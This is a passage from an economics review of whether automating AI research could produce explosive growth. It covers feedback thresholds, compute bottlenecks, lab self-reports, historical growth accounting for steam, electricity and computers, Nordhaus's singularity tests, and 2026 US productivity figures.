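The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed return to research. The next table varies that return and keeps the other inputs at the values Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Algorithms' efficiency multiplies each year by | Research effort multiplies each year by | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |
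| 2.5 | 3 | 18% |
| 3 | 10 | 32% |

Researchers have published all three rates of algorithmic progress. The tenfold estimate, from Epoch AI's Anson Ho, covers the whole process of developing a model, while the estimates of 2.5 and 3 cover only its initial training. If the tenfold rate is right, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because companies use far more AI in their research than they did in 2024. Unless algorithms are also improving faster, the return would then be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

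The 9% estimate is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. METR's survey found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points end at a different model, Opus 4.8.

Even if staff really did become four times as productive, research would not, because it also needs compute. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each 1% gain in staff productivity therefore raises research effort by about a third of 1%, the fourfold gain multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

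An average since early 2025 can also hide a faster recent gain. If staff productivity had doubled over the last five of the 16 points, the latest gain would be 15% per point. The evidence is consistent with a loop well below the threshold or one close to it, so the calibration is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging how close the loop is to the threshold. The most useful measurement would be a randomised trial inside a laboratory, with some teams using a newer model and others an older one.

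Another problem is that better algorithms may need more compute to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithms have improved mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available. In that case, automated researchers could make many discoveries in a year, but the discoveries would not produce a better model until the next data centre was built.

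Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived a similar threshold of one from an independent model. In his model, more money and compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so a steep benchmark trend is not evidence of a feedback loop. A loop above the threshold can look ordinary at first because the time needed to build each new model limits how fast it can accelerate. If each gain produces 1.5 times as much further gain and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much compute the company has.

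Self-amplification can also end as researchers exhaust one approach. Further gains get harder to find, and the feedback falls below the threshold until someone finds a new approach. Burtsev adds that several companies that learn enough from one another could cross the threshold together even if none crosses it alone. Measurements from a single laboratory could therefore understate feedback across the industry.

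### What the laboratories report about themselves

Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that AI companies have reported on how much AI contributes to their own research. These companies benefit when people think their models are powerful.

| Company | Measure | Reported figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff members' own estimate of their productivity with Claude | About 4 times |
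| Anthropic | Lines of code added to its products per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 64% in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that internal coding models use | 100 times higher than six months earlier |

The eightfold increase in code is the least informative of the four, since developers on GitHub produced many times more code with AI but only 30% more releases. The OpenAI share must have been at most 1% six months earlier, because a share can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything. Still, OpenAI evidently found internal coding models worth much more of its scarce compute than before, which is better evidence than a survey answer.

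The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring judgement, which many researchers expect AI to learn last. But it covers only decisions that someone could score, and the hardest part of research is often choosing a question whose value nobody can yet judge. In tests from the companies' reports on their models, AI generally beats people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but it fails most of the complex debugging problems.

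### Whether researchers run short of compute

If AI supplies millions of virtual researchers, laboratories may not have enough computing power to test the researchers' ideas. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. A researcher with little computing power can design smaller tests and choose them more carefully, but the effects of some changes to a model appear only at full size.

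Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they could examine how far the companies shifted towards it.

| Specification | What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
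|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Total research compute | 2.58 | Compute and researchers replace each other easily |
| Frontier experiments | Experiments on the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | Neither can replace the other |

The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two specifications give different results because the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at the size of the latest one became more expensive, even as a unit of compute became cheaper. If researchers need such experiments, the companies were buying more compute just to run the same number of them.

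The difference matters a lot for automated research. Suppose compute and researchers count equally at the start, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as many researchers with no additional compute. Research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one, software alone can produce an explosion only if φ is above one. They consider this fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have already set off an explosion. If the elasticity is above one, the explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed one, and some estimates for AI software meet that condition.

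Their data are not enough to determine which specification is right. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort both results if the true ratio changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

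In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They argue that, if so, the first systems that fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without any new chips.

The result depends on how one counts research effort. Trammell and Korinek report that the compute needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, a little faster than the number of AI researchers has grown. That gives a return to research effort just above one. But the number of staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. If effort tripled each year while algorithms became only twice as efficient, the return would be 0.63.

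Epoch AI, in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes how the usual argument infers explosive growth from historical growth rates. This assumes that a hundred times as many AI researchers would speed up discovery as past hiring did. But some research has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines the design of the next. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, this limits the growth rate, however many researchers there are. AI might raise the limit by working faster and sharing what it learns immediately, but nobody has measured by how much.

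### Why one model finds almost no effect by 2030

The three Anthropic scenarios also contain an ideas production function, but faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all of them. Korinek and colleagues assume that a fixed share of GDP pays for research, so when AI raises GDP, the research budget rises by the same percentage. If GDP is 5% higher, TFP growth rises from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%.

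In the extreme scenario, research effort is 32% higher in 2030. Korinek and colleagues use a return of 0.35, based on Bloom and colleagues, so the extra effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10% larger. Almost all of that gain comes after 2030.

Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out the feedback from new ideas to automation and better AI. In the model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do, but do not automate any tasks or improve AI. The scenarios fix AI's abilities in advance, so those assumed abilities must already include any speed-up from AI that improves AI. Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues, and Charles Jones also co-wrote the one with Aghion, so the contrast with explosive growth reflects how they set up this model rather than a dispute between rival groups.

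The assumption that AI helps research only as much as it helps the rest of the economy is probably too cautious. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to AI of eleven occupational groups. If AI doubled research effort in every field and λ were one, TFP growth would at first double from 1% to 2% a year. Over three and a half years, this would add about as much to TFP as everything else in the substantial scenario. The small result therefore holds only if AI does not greatly speed up research outside AI labs.

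### From AI research to growth elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The core loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at making models train faster, a task whose results computers can check automatically, without getting much better at running a building site or a school. Progress would then be fastest in software, mathematics and similar work, and software is only about 2% of the economy.

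Even the improvement of AI could stall after a spurt. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them, the most it can do is halve the compute that training needs. Other gains are also limited. For example, a program that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed by using them fully.

Research in other fields often depends on the physical world. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design shortens the whole process by only a fifth. Having more candidates may improve the choice of what to test, but doctors still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results. Trammell and Korinek raise a similar possibility for research in general: useful discoveries may depend on information from actual production. In that case, a million virtual engineers would learn only as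 fast as factories tried out their designs.

AI could also weaken the incentive to do research. A company that invents a better product profits from it until a competitor improves on it. If AI shortens that period, fewer inventions repay their cost. In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which partial automation of research slows growth for this reason. Governments could counter the effect by paying for more research, so it is a weaker obstacle than the need for physical tests.

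Public opposition may slow growth in computing power. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Narrow progress in AI may have wider effects. An AI system that searches for better algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in robotics, medicine and any other field where data are scarce. Trammell and Korinek add that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do all the work in production. A temporary burst of discovery could then make growth permanently faster, even at the low returns to research that Bloom and colleagues found. The burst would have to last long enough to produce general-purpose robots as well as better software, and the laboratories' figures so far cover only software.

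## How past claims of faster growth fared

Economists cannot yet observe how automated research would affect growth, but they have checked several earlier claims that a technology had transformed the economy or soon would. They have decades of data on steam, electricity and computers.

### Steam

Steam engines are the symbol of the Industrial Revolution, so one might expect them to explain much of Britain's growth between 1780 and 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, tested this with growth accounting. (A general purpose technology is one that keeps improving for a long time, spreads to many uses and prompts other inventions.) He counted the growth in steam equipment and the fall in the cost of steam power:

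*contribution to growth = (steam capital's share of income × growth of steam capital per worker) + yearly cost saving as a share of GDP*

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from the engines was 2.2% of national income, so the additional engines added 0.09 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. The cost of running one horsepower for a year also fell, from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. This lower cost saved 1.84% of GDP on the 9.7 million horsepower in use by 1910, which added about 0.05 points a year to growth. Crafts calculated separately that railways added another 0.07 points.

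The table compares his results with those of Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who applied the same method to computers, software and telecoms equipment in the United States.

| Technology | Period | From more equipment per worker | From better or cheaper equipment | Total, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
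| | 1830–1850 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to economic growth during the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 steam had only just matched water as a source of power. Watt's engine needed two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century to produce the same power, and for many businesses a water wheel was cheaper. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

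Railways raised growth sooner after their introduction than steam engines did. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 British railways had cost the equivalent of 30% of a year's GDP. They added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1850 and 1870. The railway spending is a useful comparison for AI investment because the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues requires additional capital worth about half a year's GDP over three and a half years.

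Growth accounting misses the benefits that spread beyond the owners of the equipment. Better engines probably helped factories to grow larger and to cluster in cities after 1850. Crafts expects that counting such benefits would push steam's effect further into the second half of the century, since earlier studies found these benefits negligible before 1850. The comparison with computers is also biased because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts estimates adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the American figures. This is too little to change the ranking. The rows add up to a rise in British output per worker of roughly 23% from steam over 150 years, and a rise in the American figure of about 30% from information technology in less than thirty.

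### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David, whose estimate Crafts cites, estimated that electricity gave American growth its main boost about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. David explained that mill owners sensibly kept the central drive shaft for so long because their old plants still worked and scrapping them did not pay. Much of the gain had to wait until firms built new plants. In a plant designed for small motors, the owner could put the machines on one floor in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

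David made this argument around 1990 in reply to people disappointed with computers. US productivity growth picked up about five years later, which counts in his favour. But he did not say when growth would pick up, and the same argument could be made for a technology that never raises productivity.

The length of these delays also depends on the starting date. Crafts put the lag for steam at about 80 years after Watt's engine, while the published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after it. For AI, counting could start with the machine learning of the early 2010s or with ChatGPT in 2022, and the choice would shift a forecast based on past lags by a decade. Brynjolfsson puts electricity's delay at about thirty years and expects AI's to be shorter.

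### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Fortune (2026) and many others still quote the line, and economists call the puzzle it describes the Solow paradox.

The table above suggests that the productivity statistics did reflect the effect of computers. US labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990, and information technology accounted for 0.68 points of that, or half. Growth looked poor because everything else contributed so little. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) concludes that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers sooner.

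Productivity growth then rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. Information technology's contribution rose by 0.92 points, slightly more than the 0.89-point increase in productivity growth, so by this method it explains the whole acceleration. Firms bought far more computers, and the industries that made them became much more productive. These industries produced only 2.5% of output, but their TFP rose by about 30% a year, which added 0.77 points to the growth of the whole economy.

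Accounting of this kind does not measure how fast the economy would have grown without computers, because firms might have bought other machines instead and some of the growth would have happened anyway. The benefits also spread beyond the computer industry. The Economist, in an article republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, attributes much of the 1990s revival to retailers, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.

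In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) report that productivity grew by over 2.8% a year during the boom, in the decade to 2005, and then at half that rate. They calculate that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if the faster pace had continued. An additional 1.4 points a year for ten years makes output per hour about 15% higher, but growth afterwards was no faster than before the boom. Computers therefore seem to have raised the level of productivity substantially without a lasting increase in its growth rate. Extending the 1996–2001 trend would have given badly wrong projections within a decade, even though the technology kept improving.

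Economists still disagree about why the boom ended. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thinks it was a one-time gain from putting computers into offices and shops, and that later inventions matter less than plumbing or electric power did. Others think good ideas remain but have become harder to find. If Brynjolfsson's J-curve is right, a slowdown between two booms is normal.

### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

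Gordon and Brynjolfsson have bet $400 on US productivity growth. Brynjolfsson wins if growth in private businesses outside farming averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The average in the 2010s was 1.1%. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post on the blog geekway, quotes the terms. The blogger founded a company with Brynjolfsson and wants him to win.

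Gordon told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that smartphones and apps had brought only modest gains compared with replacing horses by trucks. He also doubts AI can automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much. Brynjolfsson pointed to double-digit gains in workplace trials. Brynjolfsson was ahead in their bet in early 2025, and it remains open. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gives him a 66% chance of winning, based on forecasts from only 14 people.

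Even Gordon, the best-known pessimist, has overestimated growth, which shows how difficult forecasting it is. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he forecast growth of 2.05% a year in the same measure from 2007 to 2027, and called the implied growth in living standards the slowest in American history. Growth in the 2010s was about half the rate he forecast.

Simple extrapolation does no better. In *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth*, the Economic Policy Institute tested using average growth in recent years to predict the next five. For US businesses outside farming, the forecasts missed by an average of 0.86 percentage points a year when based on the past five years, and by 0.76 when based on the past forty. Both errors are larger than the 0.7-point gap between the bet's threshold and the average of the 2010s. Most of the mainstream estimates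 of AI's contribution are also smaller than these errors or about the same size, so a decade of good or bad productivity growth will be weak evidence of which estimate was right.

Even a clear win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence about generative AI. The bet doesn't depend on what causes the growth, and the economist Daniel Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win, thinks any AI effect now in the statistics comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. The bet also doesn't test whether growth could become explosive, since its 1.8% threshold is a full percentage point below the growth rate of the computer boom.

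### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Some technologists expected computers to do much more than produce a boom. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, argued that exponential progress in computing would lead to a singularity in the first half of this century. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus made the idea testable by defining the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year.

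He estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This alone doesn't determine what happens to total output, because people also need food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. As in the models of automation, the effect depends on whether the elasticity of substitution, here between information and everything else, is above one. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

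The wait is long because the formula, with this elasticity, requires effective capital per worker to grow almost 8,000-fold for capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%. Growth in the simulation passes 20% when capital's share is roughly 80%.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending shares fell slightly where prices fell most, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Communications and information products were an exception, with falling prices and rising shares, though he found no consistent pattern within that group.

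He then applied six tests to production, which is the only side of the economy where his model allows unlimited growth.

| Test | Sign of approaching runaway growth | What US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above one | Close to one, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
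| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 before it reaches 80% |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960, and recently almost flat | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, though the share of computers themselves had fallen recently | Positive, but more than a century away |
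| Hidden productivity growth | Fast TFP growth in industries that buy information technology | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses the common objection that statisticians miss much of what digital technology produces. If they underestimated how much computers and software had improved, industries that use them would appear to grow faster than their measured inputs could explain. Nordhaus found no general sign of this. The test can't detect free services that go straight to consumers, since no industry uses those as an input.

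Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which is hard to dispute for the technology of 1960–2014. Even Kurzweil conceded in a 2024 book that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. The dates in the table deserve much less weight than that conclusion, because they assume that capital's share will keep rising at its recent pace. A machine that could suddenly do many more jobs would change that pace, and Nordhaus's tests would detect the change only after it had begun.

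### Rerunning the tests

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats three of the six tests every month, on productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. Its twelve indicators also include other series, such as electricity generation. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010, and checks where the actual figures fall among the simulations. A figure in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence.

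In July 2026 the lab rated two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. By chance alone, one would expect two or three of the twelve to rate as mild or strong. Six did, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the indicators overlap and the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both rising long before generative AI. The lab rated growth in output, labour productivity and TFP, which would matter most, as neutral.

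Nordhaus's published data and code (2021) make a full rerun easier to start, but it would need more than updated numbers. The lab left out substitution between capital and labour because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of it. It also left out hidden productivity growth because there are no regular data, but it plans to add a measure from its own research on the benefits that GDP misses.

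A deeper problem with capital per unit of output is that Nordhaus and the lab disagree about which way it should move. Nordhaus expects it to rise as capital accumulates and improves, while the lab thinks it would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more and more. The answer depends partly on whether a chip that is twice as fast counts as one unit of capital or two, so anyone repeating the test has to settle that first.

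A few AI developers now account for much of the investment in computing, so the national share of information capital could rise quickly while most firms change little. A rerun of the test would also be more informative if it separated these developers from the firms that use their products.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

All the tests so far use at most 250 years of data. Over several thousand years, growth has clearly sped up, and some researchers see in this a case for explosive growth that doesn't depend on any one technology. They fit world output to a rule of the form

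*growth rate = constant × output^B*

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate) years. With *B* at 0.5 and growth of 3%, that takes 67 years, and each doubling of output takes about 71% as long as the one before.

Michael Kremer proposed a reason for this pattern in 1993. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until food ran short. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the population to grow again. He found that the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its size for most of history. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, those that started with more people had made faster technological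 progress. This is perhaps the best evidence for the theory, because it does not depend on the timing of world growth.

David Roodman fitted a version of the rule, allowing for random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his central projection, output became infinite around the middle of this century. He took this as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast. Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the study of feedback between research fields, drew on Roodman's work in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 30% annual growth in world output was plausible by 2100 if AI could replace human workers.

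The early data are a weakness. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so researchers mostly multiply a rough population estimate by an assumed income close to subsistence. If a series shows output doubling between the years 1 and 1000, growth was 0.07% a year. But if output in the year 1 was actually 50% higher than estimated, growth was only 0.03%. A curve fitted to a few dozen such points can't reliably distinguish smooth acceleration from long periods of slow growth followed by a sudden jump around 1800.

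In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report, Korinek writes that he thinks the Industrial Revolution was a break in how the economy worked, and that several unrelated processes may have happened to produce something like a smooth curve. As a warning against extrapolation, he notes that if living things had kept growing in size as they did from single cells to dinosaurs, some animals would now be tall enough to reach the moon. Davidson agreed that every existing growth model might leave out something important.

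The population feedback has also stopped. As countries grew richer, people began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more potential inventors. Davidson accepts this and trusts the accelerating models only if AI restores the feedback by letting the economy turn output into additional workers. Korinek's more general condition is that growth accelerates if doubling everything the economy can accumulate, such as machines and knowledge, more than doubles output. He also points out that the historical curve can't predict when AI of this kind will arrive, because the curve applies again only once that AI exists. A forecast would need evidence that machines have slowly been getting better at replacing labour in general, and he sees no clear sign of that in the data.

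The record of the richest countries is the strongest objection to a smooth curve of accelerating growth. US output per person grew by an average of about 2% a year from 1870 to 2007 (Fernald 2016), which made it about 15 times as large. If growth had followed the rule above with *B* at 0.5, it would have risen from 2% to almost 8%. World growth did rise for much of the twentieth century, but partly because poorer countries were adopting methods that richer ones already had.

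Davidson replied that steady growth should be the exception, because models of research-driven growth produce it only when a parameter has exactly the right value. Korinek was not persuaded, because every theory that makes predictions, including Newton's physics, has to impose precise restrictions. He would put some weight on steady growth, some on acceleration, and a significant amount on neither pattern continuing.

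### Growth by constant amounts

Even a constant growth rate might be too optimistic an assumption. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon asked whether TFP grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, or additively, by a constant amount, so that its growth rate falls over time. He estimated both models on earlier data, used them to forecast later TFP, and found that the additive model did better for the United States and most other countries he examined.

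The table starts with TFP at 100 and growing by 1% a year, the rate that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI.

| Years from now | TFP if it grows by 1% a year | TFP if it rises by 1 point a year | Growth rate in the additive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110.5 | 110 | 0.91% |
| 30 | 135 | 130 | 0.77% |
| 50 | 164 | 150 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 270 | 200 | 0.50% |

The choice between an exponential and an additive baseline makes almost no difference to a ten-year projection, but over longer periods it changes what counts as an effect of AI. If TFP is still growing by 1% a year in thirty years, an economist with an exponential baseline will conclude that AI added nothing to growth that year, while one with an additive baseline will conclude that something added 0.23 points.

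Under additive growth with capital deepening, output per worker rises by more than TFP. Living standards therefore improve by a larger dollar amount each year, even though the percentage growth rate falls.

The finding that TFP grows by a fixed amount each year fits Nordhaus's data since the 1950s, when TFP growth peaked and began to fall. It doesn't fit the earlier decades, when growth was rising, unless the yearly amount increased. Philippon finds such a break in the United States around 1930, about when electricity had spread through industry. The steady 2% that Fernald and Jones describe could therefore be an average of a slow period, a fast one and a slowdown. But a rule that allows breaks is easier to fit to any history, and similar curves are hard to tell apart when TFP varies a lot from year to year. The evidence casts doubt on a constant 2% baseline over fifty years, but it isn't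 strong enough to justify replacing that baseline with a straight line.

If AI is like electricity, it could increase the amount TFP gains each year. That would be a great improvement, but TFP would grow along a steeper straight line rather than exponentially.

### Technologies that replace labour generally

Information technology added at most 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, and steam added at most 0.4 to Britain's. By these measures, Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points for AI is close to the largest gain of the past 250 years, and the 4.7 points in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be unprecedented. Projections above about two points a year depend on AI being fundamentally different from earlier technologies.

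There is a good argument that AI could affect growth differently from earlier technologies. Nordhaus points out that an airline doubles its pilots' productivity when it cuts the crew from two pilots to one, but that going from one pilot to none removes labour from the calculation altogether. Trammell and Korinek explain that steam, electricity and computers all left people with essential work to do, so growth has depended on making workers more productive. Economists therefore can't tell from past data how fast an economy would grow if machines could replace workers in general.

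Slow growth today is thus weak evidence against explosive growth later, because we would expect it whether general replacement of labour is fifteen years away or impossible. Evidence about replacement itself would be more useful, and one of the Stanford indicators comes close to measuring it. The indicator is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up with owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines made electronics, and everything that goes into them, without people. So far it is flat or falling slightly.

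Past experience remains a good guide as long as weak links limit output. They could do so even after AI has taken over all office work, because an insurer with no human clerks would still depend on builders to repair houses and doctors to treat patients.

GDP might also fail to reflect a transformation. Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other, one of humans and one of AIs. The AIs' economy doubles every year, but the humans buy only a few services from it and pay more for energy because the AIs' demand raises its price. Human GDP grows only modestly. Korinek considers something like this one of the central possibilities. If it happened, none of the tests of GDP and productivity growth would detect an acceleration, even while AI advanced explosively.

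## What productivity statistics, interest rates and forecasters show now

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. An annual rate scales one quarter's growth up to a full year, so the economy was about 1.1% larger in the third quarter than in the second. BEA also adds up everyone's income, which in principle gives the same total, and that measure grew at an annual rate of 4.4%.

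US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose by 3.7% while hours hardly changed. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

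That average puts Brynjolfsson well ahead in his bet with Gordon. He needs growth of 1.8% a year over the 2020s in nearly the same measure. After almost seven years at 2.2%, about 1% a year until the end of 2029 would be enough.

Figures for single quarters are much less informative because the agencies keep revising them. The table uses figures from BEA, The Tribune, The Nightly, Quartz (2026) and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

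| Quarter | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | GDP | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | Labour productivity | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | Labour productivity | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |

BLS calculated its 3.6% productivity growth figure before BEA raised its GDP figure, so the 3.6% will probably change too. If the whole GDP revision fell on businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of output, productivity growth would be near 5%. Revisions to hours worked can also change productivity growth. Early in 2026, BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year without changing output, because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025.

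Final figures are noisy too. In a typical year, US productivity growth is roughly 1.5 percentage points above or below its trend. With that much variation, it would take about nine years of data to detect a one-point rise in the trend by the usual statistical standard, and 36 years to detect a half-point rise. Explosive growth that raised the trend by five points would show up within a year or so.

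### How much of the pickup comes from AI

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026.

The main argument for this view is timing. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* reports that GDP per hour grew 1.9% a year over 2020–25, compared with 1.0% over 2010–19. ChatGPT was released almost halfway through the faster period. Morningstar suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving technology.

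Tighter immigration policy may also have raised output per worker, according to the Economist article that The Nightly republished. The policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. If 1% of a country's workers leave and each produced half the average, output per remaining worker rises by 0.5% although nobody has become more productive. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. The article also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found underlying productivity gains close to zero once it excluded the effect of investment.

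The timing argument is not conclusive, however, because an earlier cause could have faded by 2025 just as AI took over, and the average would look the same. Direct estimates of AI's contribution are a better guide, though they are rough. According to The Economist, the share of US working hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Multiplying that 1.6-point rise by the 15–30% gains found in workplace studies suggests that AI added 0.25–0.5 points to productivity growth. The Economist considers this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively.

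A newer survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar gain. Researchers asked workers who use AI how much longer their tasks would have taken without it, and estimated a productivity gain of about 5%, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. If that estimate is right and about 41% of workers use AI, the gain across the workforce is about 2%, or half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. The developers in METR's study badly overestimated their own speed, so this self-reported estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low.

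Some studies find more of an effect. The national accounts do not measure AI separately, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The result is less robust if they assume a different date for when AI became widespread.

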